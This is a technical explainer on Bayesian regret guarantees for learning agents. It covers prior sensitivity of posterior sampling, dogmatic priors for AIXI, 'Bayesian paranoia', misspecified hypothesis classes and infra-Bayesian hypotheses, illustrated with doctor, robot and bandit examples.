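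So a class that contains every environment of moderate description length has no useful worst-case bound over a realistic horizon. A Bayesian bound can still be small if the prior gives the lock-like environments very little total weight. Whether it is acceptable to rely on that bound depends on how sure we are that our world isn't one of them.

More ordinary classes have a milder form of the same problem. The warehouse robot's 1,000 states record its position and load. If its movements also depend on its battery charge, described in ten levels, there are 10,000 states. The number of episodes needed for an average loss of 1% then rises tenfold by the leading term, to $10^{11}$, and a hundredfold by the lower-order term, to $10^{13}$. With nine more ten-level variables, such as wheel wear and the people nearby, the leading term alone requires $10^{20}$ episodes.

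The designer can avoid this by assuming structure, for example that wheel wear and battery charge affect the robot separately, or by leaving variables out. Both make the class and the bound smaller. But if the assumption is false, the true environment is not in the class, so it can't be a draw from the prior, and the identity that turned regret into prediction error no longer applies.

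## How much the guarantee depends on the prior

Even if the true environment is in the class, we may learn little from a Bayesian regret bound about how the agent does there. An environment with a small prior weight adds almost nothing to the average regret, however badly the agent does in it.

Suppose the prior probability that the new drug is good is 0.001 instead of 0.1 in the example of the doctor with 100 patients. Under posterior sampling, the doctor prescribes the new drug to each patient with probability 0.001 until someone has tried it, so there is a 90% chance that nobody ever does. If the new drug is good, the expected regret is at least 36 cures out of a possible 40. Yet the Bayesian regret is below 0.1 cures. The good case adds at most 0.001 × 40 to the average, and the bad case adds about as little because the doctor rarely prescribes the new drug.

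### From the average to a single world

Regret is never negative, since no policy beats the one that knows the environment. So we can drop every term of the average except one, and what remains is no larger than the whole:

$$w(\mu)\,R_T(\pi,\mu)\;\le\;\text{BR}_T(\pi)\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad R_T(\pi,\mu)\;\le\;\frac{\text{BR}_T(\pi)}{w(\mu)}$$

Regret in one environment is at most the Bayesian regret divided by that environment's prior probability. In general we can't improve on this bound. Under the original prior, the doctor who gives everyone the old drug has a Bayesian regret of 4.0, and the probability that the new drug is good is 0.1. The bound is therefore 40, which is exactly the doctor's regret if the new drug is good.

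The division can easily make a good bound useless. The information-ratio bound for posterior sampling was 5.7 cures under the original prior. Dividing it by 0.9 shows that regret is at most 6.3 cures if the new drug is bad, but dividing it by 0.1 gives a vacuous bound of 57 cures if the new drug is good.

Osband and colleagues use the same division in an appendix to relate Bayesian regret to regret in particular environments. They show that, in any family of environments with positive prior probability, the regret of posterior sampling almost certainly eventually grows more slowly than $T^\alpha$, for any $\alpha$ above one half. They conclude that the true environment doesn't have to be a draw from the prior, as long as the prior doesn't rule it out. This is correct in the limit, but dividing by a smaller prior probability means we have to wait longer for the limit to matter. The result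 covers families because a single environment can have prior probability zero. If the cure rate could be any number between 0 and 1, each exact value would have probability zero, and we could only say something about the average over a range such as 89% to 91%.

A different calculation asks how much of the prior the bad environments can occupy. Let $b$ be the Bayesian regret per step. By Markov's inequality,

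$$w\big(\{\mu : R_T(\pi,\mu)/T \ge x\}\big)\;\le\;\frac{b}{x}$$

because if a larger share of the prior had regret of at least $x$ per step, that share alone would push the average above $b$. A Bayesian regret of 0.01 per step therefore leaves at most 2% of the prior on environments where the agent loses 0.5 or more per step.

Whether 2% is reassuring depends on where the prior came from. If a company runs the same agent in thousands of hospitals, and the prior matches how often each kind of drug turns up, the agent does this badly in at most about 2% of them. If there is only one world, the 2% is a limit on the probability the designer gave to the world being one of the bad ones. The agent could still fail completely in any single environment to which the prior gave a probability below 2%.

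Guaranteeing that only a small share of environments have high regret can take a very large number of patients. For two drugs and any prior, the information-ratio bound on Bayesian regret over $T$ patients is $\sqrt{T\ln 2}$, which is 0.01 per patient after about 7,000 patients. To guarantee that at most one in a million environments has a regret of 0.5 or more per patient, we would need a Bayesian regret of at most $5\times10^{-7}$ per patient, and the bound reaches that after about 2.8 trillion patients.

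### When the truth starts with little weight

Dividing by the prior probability works for any algorithm, so it might be too pessimistic about a particular one. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, worked out the exact dependence for posterior sampling with two actions and two hypotheses. If the true hypothesis has prior probability $p$, then in the worst case regret is of order

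$$\sqrt{T/p}\ \text{ for small } p \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{(1-p)\,T}\ \text{ for } p \text{ near } 1$$

They proved lower bounds of the same form, so no better analysis of posterior sampling could remove the $1/p$. Over a million steps, and ignoring constants, this gives:

| Prior probability of the truth | Order of regret over 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 |
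| 0.0001 | 100,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 (vacuous) |

The hard case for small $p$ resembles the doctor's problem. The old drug cures half of patients under both hypotheses, so its results can't help the doctor tell them apart. The new drug cures a fraction $\frac12+\Delta$ of patients under the true hypothesis and $\frac12-\Delta$ under the false one. Posterior sampling starts by prescribing the new drug to about one patient in $1/p$. The doctor needs about $1/\Delta^2$ results from the new drug to distinguish the hypotheses, which takes about $1/(p\Delta^2)$ patients. If $\Delta$ is about $1/\sqrt{pT}$, that is about all $T$ patients. Most of them then get the old drug, and expected cures fall short by $\Delta$ per patient, or about $\sqrt{T/p}$ in total.

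When $p$ is near 1, the agent loses reward on tests it didn't need. It keeps trying the inferior action with a probability of about $1-p$, and if the actions differ little enough, it never learns from the results which one is better. An accurate and confident prior is still very valuable here, as the top row of the table shows.

### Why the truth seldom loses its weight

Liu and Li's upper bound depends on a property of Bayes' rule. If we write $p_t$ for the posterior probability of the true hypothesis after $t$ steps, then whatever action the agent takes,

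$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,1/p_{t+1}\,\big]\;=\;1/p_t$$

where the expectation is over what the agent might observe next in the true environment. A quantity like this, whose expected next value equals its present value, is a *martingale*. To see why it holds, let $\ell_\mu(x)$ be the probability of observation $x$ under hypothesis $\mu$. Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{1}{p_{t+1}}=\frac{\sum_\mu p_t(\mu)\,\ell_\mu(x)}{p_t\,\ell_{\mu^*}(x)}$$

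We average over observations by multiplying by $\ell_{\mu^*}(x)$ and summing over $x$. The factor $\ell_{\mu^*}(x)$ cancels and the probabilities under each hypothesis sum to one, leaving only $1/p_t$.

We can check this on the first patient who takes the new drug. With a prior of 0.1 on the good case, $1/p$ starts at 10. If the drug is good, the patient is cured with probability 0.9, which raises the posterior to 0.5 and lowers $1/p$ to 2. With probability 0.1 the treatment fails, which lowers the posterior to 0.012 and raises $1/p$ to 82. The average of $1/p$ after this patient is therefore 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 82 = 10, the same as before.

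The inverse stays at $1/p$ on average, so it can't often become very large. The probability that the posterior ever falls from $p$ to a lower value $B$ is at most $B/p$. In the doctor's case, a good drug's posterior has at most a 12% chance of ever falling from 0.1 to 0.012, and the exact figure is 11%.

The proof follows the posterior until it either rises by half, to $1.5p$, or falls to $B$, and adds up the losses:

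- While the posterior is between the two values, the agent takes the better action with a probability of at least $B$. The evidence therefore accumulates at a rate of about $B\Delta^2$ per step, the wait lasts about $1/(B\Delta^2)$ steps, and each step costs at most $\Delta$.
- If the posterior falls to $B$, the proof gives up on the agent and charges it for the whole run. This costs at most $\Delta T$, with a probability of at most $B/p$.
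- If the posterior rises to $1.5p$, the argument starts again from there.

Setting $B=\sqrt{p/T}/\Delta$ makes the regret from waiting and the regret from giving up both of order $\sqrt{T/p}$. Each restart begins with a higher posterior and so adds about 18% less regret than the one before, which keeps the sum below six times the first term. A separate argument covers the period after the posterior reaches one third. The proof also assumes that no single observation favours one hypothesis over the other by more than a fixed factor, which is 9 for the doctor.

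### Simple hypotheses that take forever to find

The bound $\sqrt{T/p}$ is vacuous until $T$ exceeds $1/p$. When $p$ is 0.1, that takes only 10 steps. But a simplicity prior gives a 100-bit hypothesis a weight of about $2^{-100}$, so the bound is vacuous for roughly the first $10^{30}$ steps, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second.

In the worst case, a more careful analysis would not give a better guarantee. Suppose every false hypothesis recommends an action whose results are the same whichever hypothesis is true. An agent using posterior sampling then takes an informative action only when it happens to draw the true hypothesis, and after $10^{29}$ steps the chance that it has done so even once is still only 8%.

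Liu and Li caution that their result assumes nothing about how the hypotheses are related, and that such structure can completely change how much the guarantee depends on the prior. Suppose there are ten drugs, and the cure rate of each could be any whole percentage from 1 to 100. There are $10^{20}$ combinations, so a uniform prior gives the true one a weight of $10^{-20}$. But the doctor doesn't need to identify the true combination to choose a good drug. A result for one drug is evidence about every combination, and each drug is the best one in about a tenth of them. Strong guarantees for individual environments exist for priors like this. They depend on how much total weight the prior gives to the hypotheses that lead to good choices, and on how quickly evidence about some hypotheses informs the others.

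When a problem is well structured, regret can depend little on the prior. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) simulates agents with a Gaussian prior over the parameters of a game. Shifting the prior's mean, changing its spread tenfold or altering its correlations made little difference, and regret grew like $\sqrt{T\log T}$ every time. All of these priors were broad enough for the data to correct them, though, so this is evidence that moderate errors in the prior add little regret.

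Regret can stay high when the prior is confidently wrong. *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data* (2025), which uses a learned sequence model in place of a handwritten prior, warns that the usual guarantees for individual environments assume diffuse priors, under which the agent tries every action often enough. If the prior gives the best action too low a probability of being best, the loss per step may not go to zero. Liu and Li's lower bound shows that regret over $T$ steps can grow in proportion to $T$ when the prior probability of the truth is $1/T$.

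### Predicting is cheaper than acting

An agent that only had to predict would do far better with the same simplicity prior. Suppose it forecasts a sequence of zeros and ones that a 100-bit program generates, always choosing the digit with more posterior weight. Each wrong forecast rules out hypotheses that held at least half of the weight, so the weight of the true program at least doubles. That weight starts at $2^{-100}$ and cannot exceed 1, so the agent makes at most 100 mistakes.

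For random sequences, a similar bound applies to the total prediction error. The agent's overall forecast gives any data at least $p$ times the probability that the true hypothesis gives it. The agent's total log loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened) therefore exceeds that of the true hypothesis by at most $\ln(1/p)$, however long the sequence. For the 100-bit hypothesis, this is about 69 nats.

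Unlike a forecaster, which sees each outcome whatever it predicted, an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter (2015) make this point in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* about Bayes-optimal agents with a universal simplicity prior. Such an agent learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of those it avoids.

But acting doesn't have to cost $1/p$. Liu and Li compare posterior sampling with EXP4, a bandit algorithm that treats each hypothesis as an adviser, uses the prior as the advisers' initial weights, and also tries actions at random at a rate set by a parameter $\gamma$. Its regret is of order

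$$|\mathcal{A}|\,T\gamma+\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac1p$$

With $\gamma=1/\sqrt T$ and two actions, this is about $71\sqrt T$ for the 100-bit hypothesis. If we ignore constants, the bound stops being vacuous after about 5,000 steps instead of $10^{30}$. So the factor of $1/p$ comes from using the prior to choose which actions to test. EXP4's random tests add regret even when the prior is excellent, and when Liu and Li tune it to benefit from a good prior as much as posterior sampling does, its bound depends on a bad prior in almost the same way as posterior sampling's. Random tests also create a safety risk because they include actions that the designer had good reason to discourage.

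*Feel-good Thompson sampling* makes posterior sampling more likely to try untested actions without making it choose completely at random. It multiplies the posterior weight of each hypothesis by a bonus that grows with the highest reward the hypothesis predicts. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced the method after finding that ordinary posterior sampling doesn't favour optimistic hypotheses strongly enough. *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling* (2026) explains that if most of the posterior weight is on hypotheses that underestimate an action's reward, ordinary sampling may choose that action too rarely to correct the mistake.

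In one version, the bonus accumulates over time. In the doctor example, the cure rate is 0.9 in the good case and at most 0.5 in the bad case, so with a bonus factor of $e^{0.5\times\text{reward}}$ per patient, the odds of the good case grow by a factor of $e^{0.2}$ with each patient. Starting from a prior of 0.001, the good case reaches even odds after about 35 patients, without a single result in its favour. This helps when the neglected drug is a good one, but it also makes the agent more likely to try a dangerous one.

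### Running with a slightly wrong prior

A designer might accept that no agent can recover quickly from a terrible prior, and hope that theirs is only slightly wrong. For a fixed policy, the effect of an error in the prior is easy to calculate. In *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) point out that with two environments, plotting a fixed policy's expected reward against the probability of one of them gives a straight line. The best achievable expected reward is a curve that bends upwards. If a policy is optimal for one prior, its line touches the curve at that prior and lies below it on either side.

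The doctor's best rule for a prior of 0.1 does better than the three-patient trial if fewer than about 35% of new drugs are good, and worse if more are.

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove a general bound for posterior sampling. They measure the error by *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two priors give to any set of environments. Suppose environments come from one prior and the agent uses another at distance $\varepsilon$. Over $H$ steps, with average rewards in a range of width $B$, the agent earns at most

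$$2H^2\,\varepsilon\,B$$

less than it would have earned with the correct prior. With 100 steps, a range of 1 and a distance of 0.001, this is 20 out of a possible 100.

The factor $H^2$ comes from compounding. After any number of steps, the posteriors from the two priors differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ on average, so at each step there is at most a 0.2% chance that the agent acts differently because of the error. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one different action is at most 20%. One different action can change everything the agent observes afterwards, so the proof counts it as a loss of 100, the maximum for the whole run.

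Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors for which the loss is close to $H^2\varepsilon/2$, provided that there are many more actions than steps and $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/H$. In the example, that would be about 5. The loss is therefore not just an artifact of the proof. Not all algorithms that use a prior have such a guarantee. For example, an algorithm that always takes an action if the prior gives that action any chance of being best could behave completely differently after a tiny change in the prior.

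Exact Bayes-optimal planning is less sensitive to errors in the prior, at least on average. When rewards are between 0 and 1, changing the prior by $\varepsilon$ changes the expected reward of any fixed policy by at most $\varepsilon H$. The agent's policy is the best one under the wrong prior, so its expected reward under the correct prior is at most $2\varepsilon H$ below the best possible. In the example this bound is 0.2, a hundredth of the bound for posterior sampling.

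Both results are averages over the correct prior, so they share Bayesian regret's weakness when there is just one world. Suppose one warehouse in a thousand has a floor too weak for a loaded robot, and the designer's prior gives such warehouses a probability of one in a million. That prior may be only about 0.001 away from the correct one, yet all the loss may occur in the warehouses with weak floors. To apply the posterior-sampling bound to a single world, we can let the correct prior give the true environment probability 1. The distance between the priors is then $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the agent's prior gives that environment, and for 100 steps the bound is vacuous unless $p$ is above 0.995.

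Simchowitz and colleagues consider repeated tasks, such as a website recommending articles to one new reader after another. They note that a "grain of truth", a small prior weight on the right answer, is enough over a very long run but is little use to an agent that gets only a few attempts with each reader. The website can instead learn the prior from earlier readers. In one experiment, each task had six actions and ten steps. An agent that estimated both the average rewards and their correlations from 5,000 earlier tasks did almost as well as one with the correct prior, while an agent that estimated only the averages levelled off well below that level.

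When rewards are successes or failures and each action has its own independent prior, the number of tasks required to reach a distance of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Ignoring constants, a distance of 0.001 takes on the order of a million tasks. Someone building a system for a single deployment has no such supply of earlier tasks.

### A bound that holds for every prior

Some bounds hold for every prior, including the one that Goo and Hong proved for posterior sampling. Such a bound doesn't imply that an agent's regret is small in every environment, because the agent changes along with the prior. For each prior, the theorem bounds the average regret of the agent that uses that prior, over environments drawn from it. Applying the theorem to a prior that puts all its weight on the true environment therefore bounds the regret only of an agent that starts out certain of that environment.

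For example, in a one-round game, a prize is behind either the left or the right door, and the agent opens one door. The agent's prior probability that the prize is behind the left door is 0.1.

| Rule | Regret if the prize is on the left | Regret if it is on the right | Average under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal: open the right door | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Posterior sampling: open the left door with probability 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
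| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the prior probability that the prize is on the left is $q$, the Bayes-optimal rule has an average regret equal to the smaller of $q$ and $1-q$, and posterior sampling has an average regret of $2q(1-q)$. Both averages are at most 0.5 for every prior. But if $q$ is 0.1 and the prize is on the left, the Bayes-optimal rule has a regret of 1 and posterior sampling has a regret of 0.9. Only the coin, which ignores the prior, guarantees a regret of 0.5 in both worlds.

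There is a real connection between the two kinds of guarantee, and the *minimax theorem* makes it exact:

$$\min_\pi\,\max_\mu R_T(\pi,\mu)\;=\;\max_w\,\min_\pi \text{BR}_T(\pi;w)$$

The left side is the smallest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve. The right side is the Bayesian regret of the best policy under the *least favourable prior*, the prior that makes this regret as large as possible. In the game with two doors, this prior is 50:50 and both sides are 0.5. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) gives a short proof for a finite set of environments. It treats the problem as a game between an experimenter, who chooses a policy, and nature, which chooses an environment. It then applies von Neumann's theorem that when both players may randomise, it doesn't matter who commits first.

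In the settings it covers, the theorem implies that if for every prior some agent has Bayesian regret of at most $B$, then a single policy exists whose regret is at most $B$, or as close to it as we like, in every environment. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, use this to prove a worst-case bound of $\sqrt{2kT}$ for bandits with $k$ arms where an adversary fixes all the losses in advance, half the best previous bound. They note that the argument proves a suitable algorithm exists without producing it.

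Knowing the least favourable prior isn't enough either. At 50:50, always opening the left door and tossing a coin are both Bayes-optimal, but always opening the left door has a regret of 1 if the prize is on the right. To be protected, the designer has to choose a policy for its worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues computed approximate versions of such policies for several small reinforcement learning problems. The least favourable prior differed between problems, and the resulting policies were more robust than ones built on a uniform prior.

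Bubeck and Liu describe finding the best strategy for a known prior as merely a computational problem, and reserve the word "learning" for the aim of low regret in every environment. A safety guarantee for one unknown world is closer to the learning problem. But a designer who aims for low regret in every environment loses much of the benefit of the prior. If the prior of 0.1 was accurate, tossing a coin to choose a door has five times the average regret of opening the right-hand door.

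### Dogmatic priors

In the cases discussed so far, a low prior weight on the truth slows learning. It can also prevent learning altogether, even when the agent plans perfectly and has unlimited time.

The best-known example concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI is Bayes-optimal for a *universal prior*, which gives positive weight to every computable environment and typically more to those with shorter programs. A program's length depends on the programming language. This hardly matters for prediction, because changing the language adds at most a constant number of errors, but Leike and Hutter show that there is no such limit on its effect when an agent chooses actions.

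They start with any computable policy $\pi$, such as "stay in the loading bay", and an ordinary universal prior whose overall forecast is $\xi$. They then define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. If the agent ever departs from $\pi$, it receives a reward of 0 forever, which they call going to hell. The *dogmatic prior* combines the two in unequal proportions:

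$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the agent is about 95% confident in $\nu$. Rewards range from 0 to 1, so departing from $\pi$ is worth at most the remaining 5%, or more exactly 0.048. The agent therefore follows $\pi$ whenever doing so is worth more than 0.05, even if $\pi$ is worth only 0.06 and the alternative is a single attempt at a reward of 1.

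While the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ give every observation the same probability, so the agent is still 95% confident in $\nu$ after a billion steps. The prior is still universal, because it gives positive weight to every computable environment, including the true one. Leike and Hutter can bring the agent's value as close as they like to that of $\pi$ in every environment by making $\varepsilon$ small enough. Since $\pi$ can be any program, the policy that the prior enforces may be reckless or cautious.

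A small Bayesian regret bound doesn't rule this out. The policy $\pi$ is optimal in environment $\nu$, so its regret there is zero, and the other environments have only 4.8% of the prior weight in total. The Bayesian regret of $\pi$, measured in discounted value, is therefore at most 0.048. The Bayes-optimal agent minimises Bayesian regret, so its regret can't be higher than that of $\pi$. Making the prior more dogmatic lowers the bound further.

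*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the construction to classes that don't contain the mixture $\xi$ as a single environment. It gives each environment a twin that behaves identically while the agent follows $\pi$ but punishes any departure forever, then shifts most of the prior weight to the twins.

### Bayesian paranoia

Nobody would deliberately choose a prior that assigns 95% probability to hell, but Kosoy worries that simple priors may produce a milder version of the same behaviour on their own, because "this action leads to permanent disaster" is a short hypothesis. Kosoy calls this Bayesian paranoia. An agent that expects disaster from an action never takes it, and so never finds out that the action was harmless.

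Even a small prior probability of disaster can keep an agent from exploring. Say the warehouse robot earns 0.90 per step, and a shortcut through one aisle would raise this to 0.92. The robot assigns a 3% probability to the hypothesis that entering the aisle wrecks it, after which it earns nothing. The expected reward from entering is 0.97 × 0.92, or about 0.89 per step, so the robot stays out. Any probability above 2.2% has the same effect. If the aisle is in fact safe, the robot loses 0.02 per step for as long as it runs, or 20,000 over a million steps. Its observations elsewhere in the warehouse don't change the 3% unless its prior connects the aisle to what happens there.

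A longer run would help the sceptical doctor but not the robot. With 100 patients, a Bayes-optimal doctor whose prior for the good case is below about 1% never tries the new drug, because the most the doctor could gain from a test is too small. With a million patients, a prior of two in a million would justify a trial. A disappointing trial still loses only about half a cure, while the benefit of finding a good drug grows with the number of patients. For the robot, a longer run increases the possible loss as fast as the possible gain.

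Forcing the agent to explore would end the paranoia. Leike and Hutter mention extra exploration and optimism as remedies for AIXI, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) names posterior sampling as one way to explore. With a dogmatic prior at $\varepsilon=0.05$, posterior sampling would draw something other than $\nu$ about once in every 21 draws, so the agent would soon depart from $\pi$. In 97% of draws, the robot would select the hypothesis that the aisle is safe, so it would probably drive in on its first attempt. Driving in would teach it something worth 0.02 per step if the aisle is safe, but would wreck it if the 3% hypothesis is right.

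## When the true environment is not among the hypotheses

Evidence can raise a prior probability, however small, unless it is exactly zero. An environment outside the hypothesis class has prior probability zero, and Bayes' rule keeps it at zero whatever the agent observes. Dividing Bayesian regret by the true environment's prior probability gives a weak bound on regret in that environment when the prior is small, and no bound when it is zero.

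The hypotheses of an agent in the physical world normally don't include the true environment. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) points out that an exact Markov description of the real world would need an astronomically large number of states. The world is also far more computationally complex than any agent inside it, so no hypothesis class the agent could work with includes the exact truth. The warehouse robot's 1,000 states, for example, leave out wheel wear and the people nearby.

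The agent is also part of the world it is trying to model, so a complete model of that world would be bigger than the agent and wouldn't fit in its memory. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* adds a logical obstacle. If the model predicted the agent's next action, the agent could run the model and falsify the prediction by doing the opposite. People and machines as complex as the agent are equally hard to model, and they may change their behaviour because they anticipate the agent's. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose driving style human drivers learn to anticipate.

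### A bandit whose true payout is missing

Suppose an agent chooses at each step between a safe arm, which it knows pays 0.7, and an uncertain arm, which pays 1 with some fixed probability and otherwise nothing. The agent considers only two values for that probability, 0.3 and 0.8, and gives each a prior of 0.5. The true value is 0.6, so the safe arm is better.

Each payout multiplies the odds of 0.8 against 0.3 by 2.67, and each failure multiplies them by 0.29. Since 60% of pulls pay out, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

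$$0.6\ln\frac{0.8}{0.3}+0.4\ln\frac{0.2}{0.7}\approx 0.087$$

per pull. After 100 pulls the odds are typically about 6,000 to 1. An agent that uses posterior sampling ends up almost certain that the probability is 0.8, so it keeps pulling the uncertain arm and earns 0.6. It loses 0.1 per step for as long as it runs, or about 100,000 over a million steps.

The drift of 0.087 is the difference between two *relative entropies*. If the true probability is $p$ and a hypothesis says $q$, the relative entropy is

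$$D(p\,\|\,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

which is the average rate at which evidence builds up against the hypothesis, compared with the truth. It is 0.105 for the hypothesis 0.8 and 0.192 for 0.3. The posterior settles on 0.8 because its relative entropy is smaller.

More data doesn't help. After 1,000 pulls the agent has seen about 600 payouts where its favoured hypothesis predicts 800, a shortfall of almost 16 standard deviations. A statistician would reject the hypothesis at once. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, and 0.3 fits even worse. (A Bayes-optimal agent might escape by luck, if a few early failures made it give up on the uncertain arm.)

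An agent whose hypothesis class excludes the true environment can still choose the right arm. Here, it suffers a permanent loss only if the true probability is between about 0.56 and 0.7. Below that range, the posterior settles on 0.3 and the agent correctly takes the safe arm. Above it, the posterior settles on 0.8 and the agent correctly takes the uncertain arm.

### Where the regret proof fails

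For any sampled environment $\mu_k$, with best policy $\pi_k$, we can split the regret of an episode exactly:

$$\Delta_k=\big[V_{\mu^*}^{\max}-V_{\mu_k}^{\max}\big]+\big[V_{\mu_k}^{\pi_k}-V_{\mu^*}^{\pi_k}\big]$$

The proof for posterior sampling needs the first bracket to average to zero and the second, the prediction error, to shrink as data accumulate.

Once the agent in the example has settled on 0.8, the first bracket is 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1 and the second is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which add up to the loss of 0.1. The first bracket no longer averages to zero because the true environment isn't drawn from the prior. The second doesn't shrink because neither of the agent's hypotheses is close to 0.6, and the argument that it shrinks requires a confidence set that contains the truth.

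A designer who monitored prediction errors would catch this agent, but not every agent whose hypotheses exclude the true environment. Suppose instead that the safe arm gives a reward of 0.5 and the uncertain arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.55. The posterior settles on 0.3, so the agent takes the safe arm. Its prediction error there is zero, but it loses an average of 0.05 per step indefinitely compared with taking the uncertain arm.

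### What the posterior converges to

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior becomes confined to a set that may contain several hypotheses, and gave an example in which it never settles within that set. The bandit behaves this way if the true probability is about 0.561, where the two relative entropies are equal. The log odds then have no drift, so the posterior swings between near-certainty of 0.3 and near-certainty of 0.8 for as long as the agent keeps pulling. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved for much larger classes that the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy, given conditions on the class and the prior.

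Those conditions are stronger than they may sound. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, fitted polynomial curves to artificial data. About half of the points were scattered around a flat line at zero, and the rest lay exactly on the line, at the origin. The model wrongly assumed the same amount of noise everywhere, but it contained the correct curve and gave it substantial prior weight. With 100 points and polynomials up to degree 50, the Bayesian fit was a wiggly curve that predicted badly. In experiments with no limit on complexity, the posterior shifted to increasingly complex models as the data grew. The points exactly on the line caused the problem, and standard Bayesian inference worked well without them.

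Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, raises the likelihood to a power below 1, chosen from the data, so that each observation counts for less. A power of about 0.4 gave good predictions in the polynomial example. They say more study is needed to tell whether real data cause similar failures.

SafeBayes wouldn't fix the bandit agent's problem. A power of 0.4 slows the drift towards 0.8 but doesn't reverse it. Relative entropy measures how well a hypothesis predicts payouts, and here the hypothesis that predicts better leads to the worse choice. An agent certain of 0.3 would earn more despite being even more wrong about the arm.

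Adding a hypothesis for every whole percentage would fix this particular bandit, but low regret on a class, however broad, doesn't imply sensible behaviour outside it. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives a simple argument for this. Suppose a good action has a loss of 0, a bad action has a loss of 1, and the class contains every environment in which the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution over 0 and 1. Consider a policy that takes the bad action while the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to the good action when the pattern breaks. In every environment in the class, the pattern soon breaks, so the expected total loss is never much more than 2. But if the observations come from a light wired to switch off and on at alternate steps, the pattern never breaks and the policy takes the bad action forever.

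Adding finite-state machines to the class covers the alternating light, but not a light that is on only at *square-free* steps, those whose number isn't divisible by 4, 9 or any other square above 1. Some regular pattern always lies outside the class, and real environments produce regular patterns.

Nobody would design such a policy on purpose, and a Bayes-optimal agent avoids some of these absurdities, but how well it does depends on its prior. The post describes an agent that keeps taking an action that lowers its reward because its observations spell out, in Morse code, a promise of a large reward later. Each promise is broken and replaced by a new one. With the wrong prior, a Bayes-optimal agent can keep believing such promises for a sizeable fraction of its life, even though none of its hypotheses involves permanent damage.

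Results for pure prediction are more encouraging. The post reports a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane about a predictor with a universal simplicity prior. If every even-numbered bit of a sequence has the same value, the predictor learns this even when the odd-numbered bits follow no computable rule. The paper left open whether the predictor would still succeed if the even bits were noisy.

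### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Kosoy and Appel address this problem with *infra-Bayesianism*, a framework that requires less of a hypothesis. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) presents it as a way to handle environments that the agent does not or cannot consider possible at the outset.

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives the example of a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Residents make a steady total number of leisure trips, but how they divide them between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights. An ordinary hypothesis would have to give a probability for every possible division, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify the average total without fixing those probabilities. Uncertainty to which the agent assigns no single probability is called *Knightian uncertainty*.

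Formally, a hypothesis $M$ gives each action $a$ a set $M(a)$ of probability distributions over what the agent might observe. The set is convex, so it contains every mixture of its members. The agent values an action by its worst expected reward:

$$f^M(a)=\min_{P\in M(a)}\mathbb{E}_{o\sim P}[r(a,o)]$$

People sometimes value bets in a similar way. Most will pay less to bet on drawing a red ball from an urn when the mixture of red and black is unknown than when they know it is half and half. If the probability of red lies anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, a bet that pays $100 is worth $40 under the worst-case rule, whichever colour it is on.

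An environment is consistent with $M$ if its distribution over the next observation always lies in $M(a)$, whatever has happened so far. Within that limit it may change over time, react to the agent or even work against it. Regret compares the agent's reward with the best value that $M$ guarantees:

$$\text{Reg}_T(\pi,M)=\max_{\mu\text{ consistent with }M}\Big(T\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}_\mu^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\Big]\Big)$$

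Several hypotheses can be true of the same environment. If an agent has low regret for every hypothesis in the class, its average reward is close to or above the highest value that any true hypothesis guarantees.

In the bandit, we can replace "0.3" and "0.8" with "at least 0.3" and "at least 0.8". A true probability of 0.6 is then consistent with the weaker hypothesis, under which the agent can guarantee an average reward of 0.7 by pulling the safe arm. An agent with sublinear regret for both hypotheses therefore can't settle for a long-run average of 0.6.

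| True probability | Best possible reward per step | Posterior sampling with "0.3" and "0.8" | Guarantee from "at least 0.3" and "at least 0.8" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

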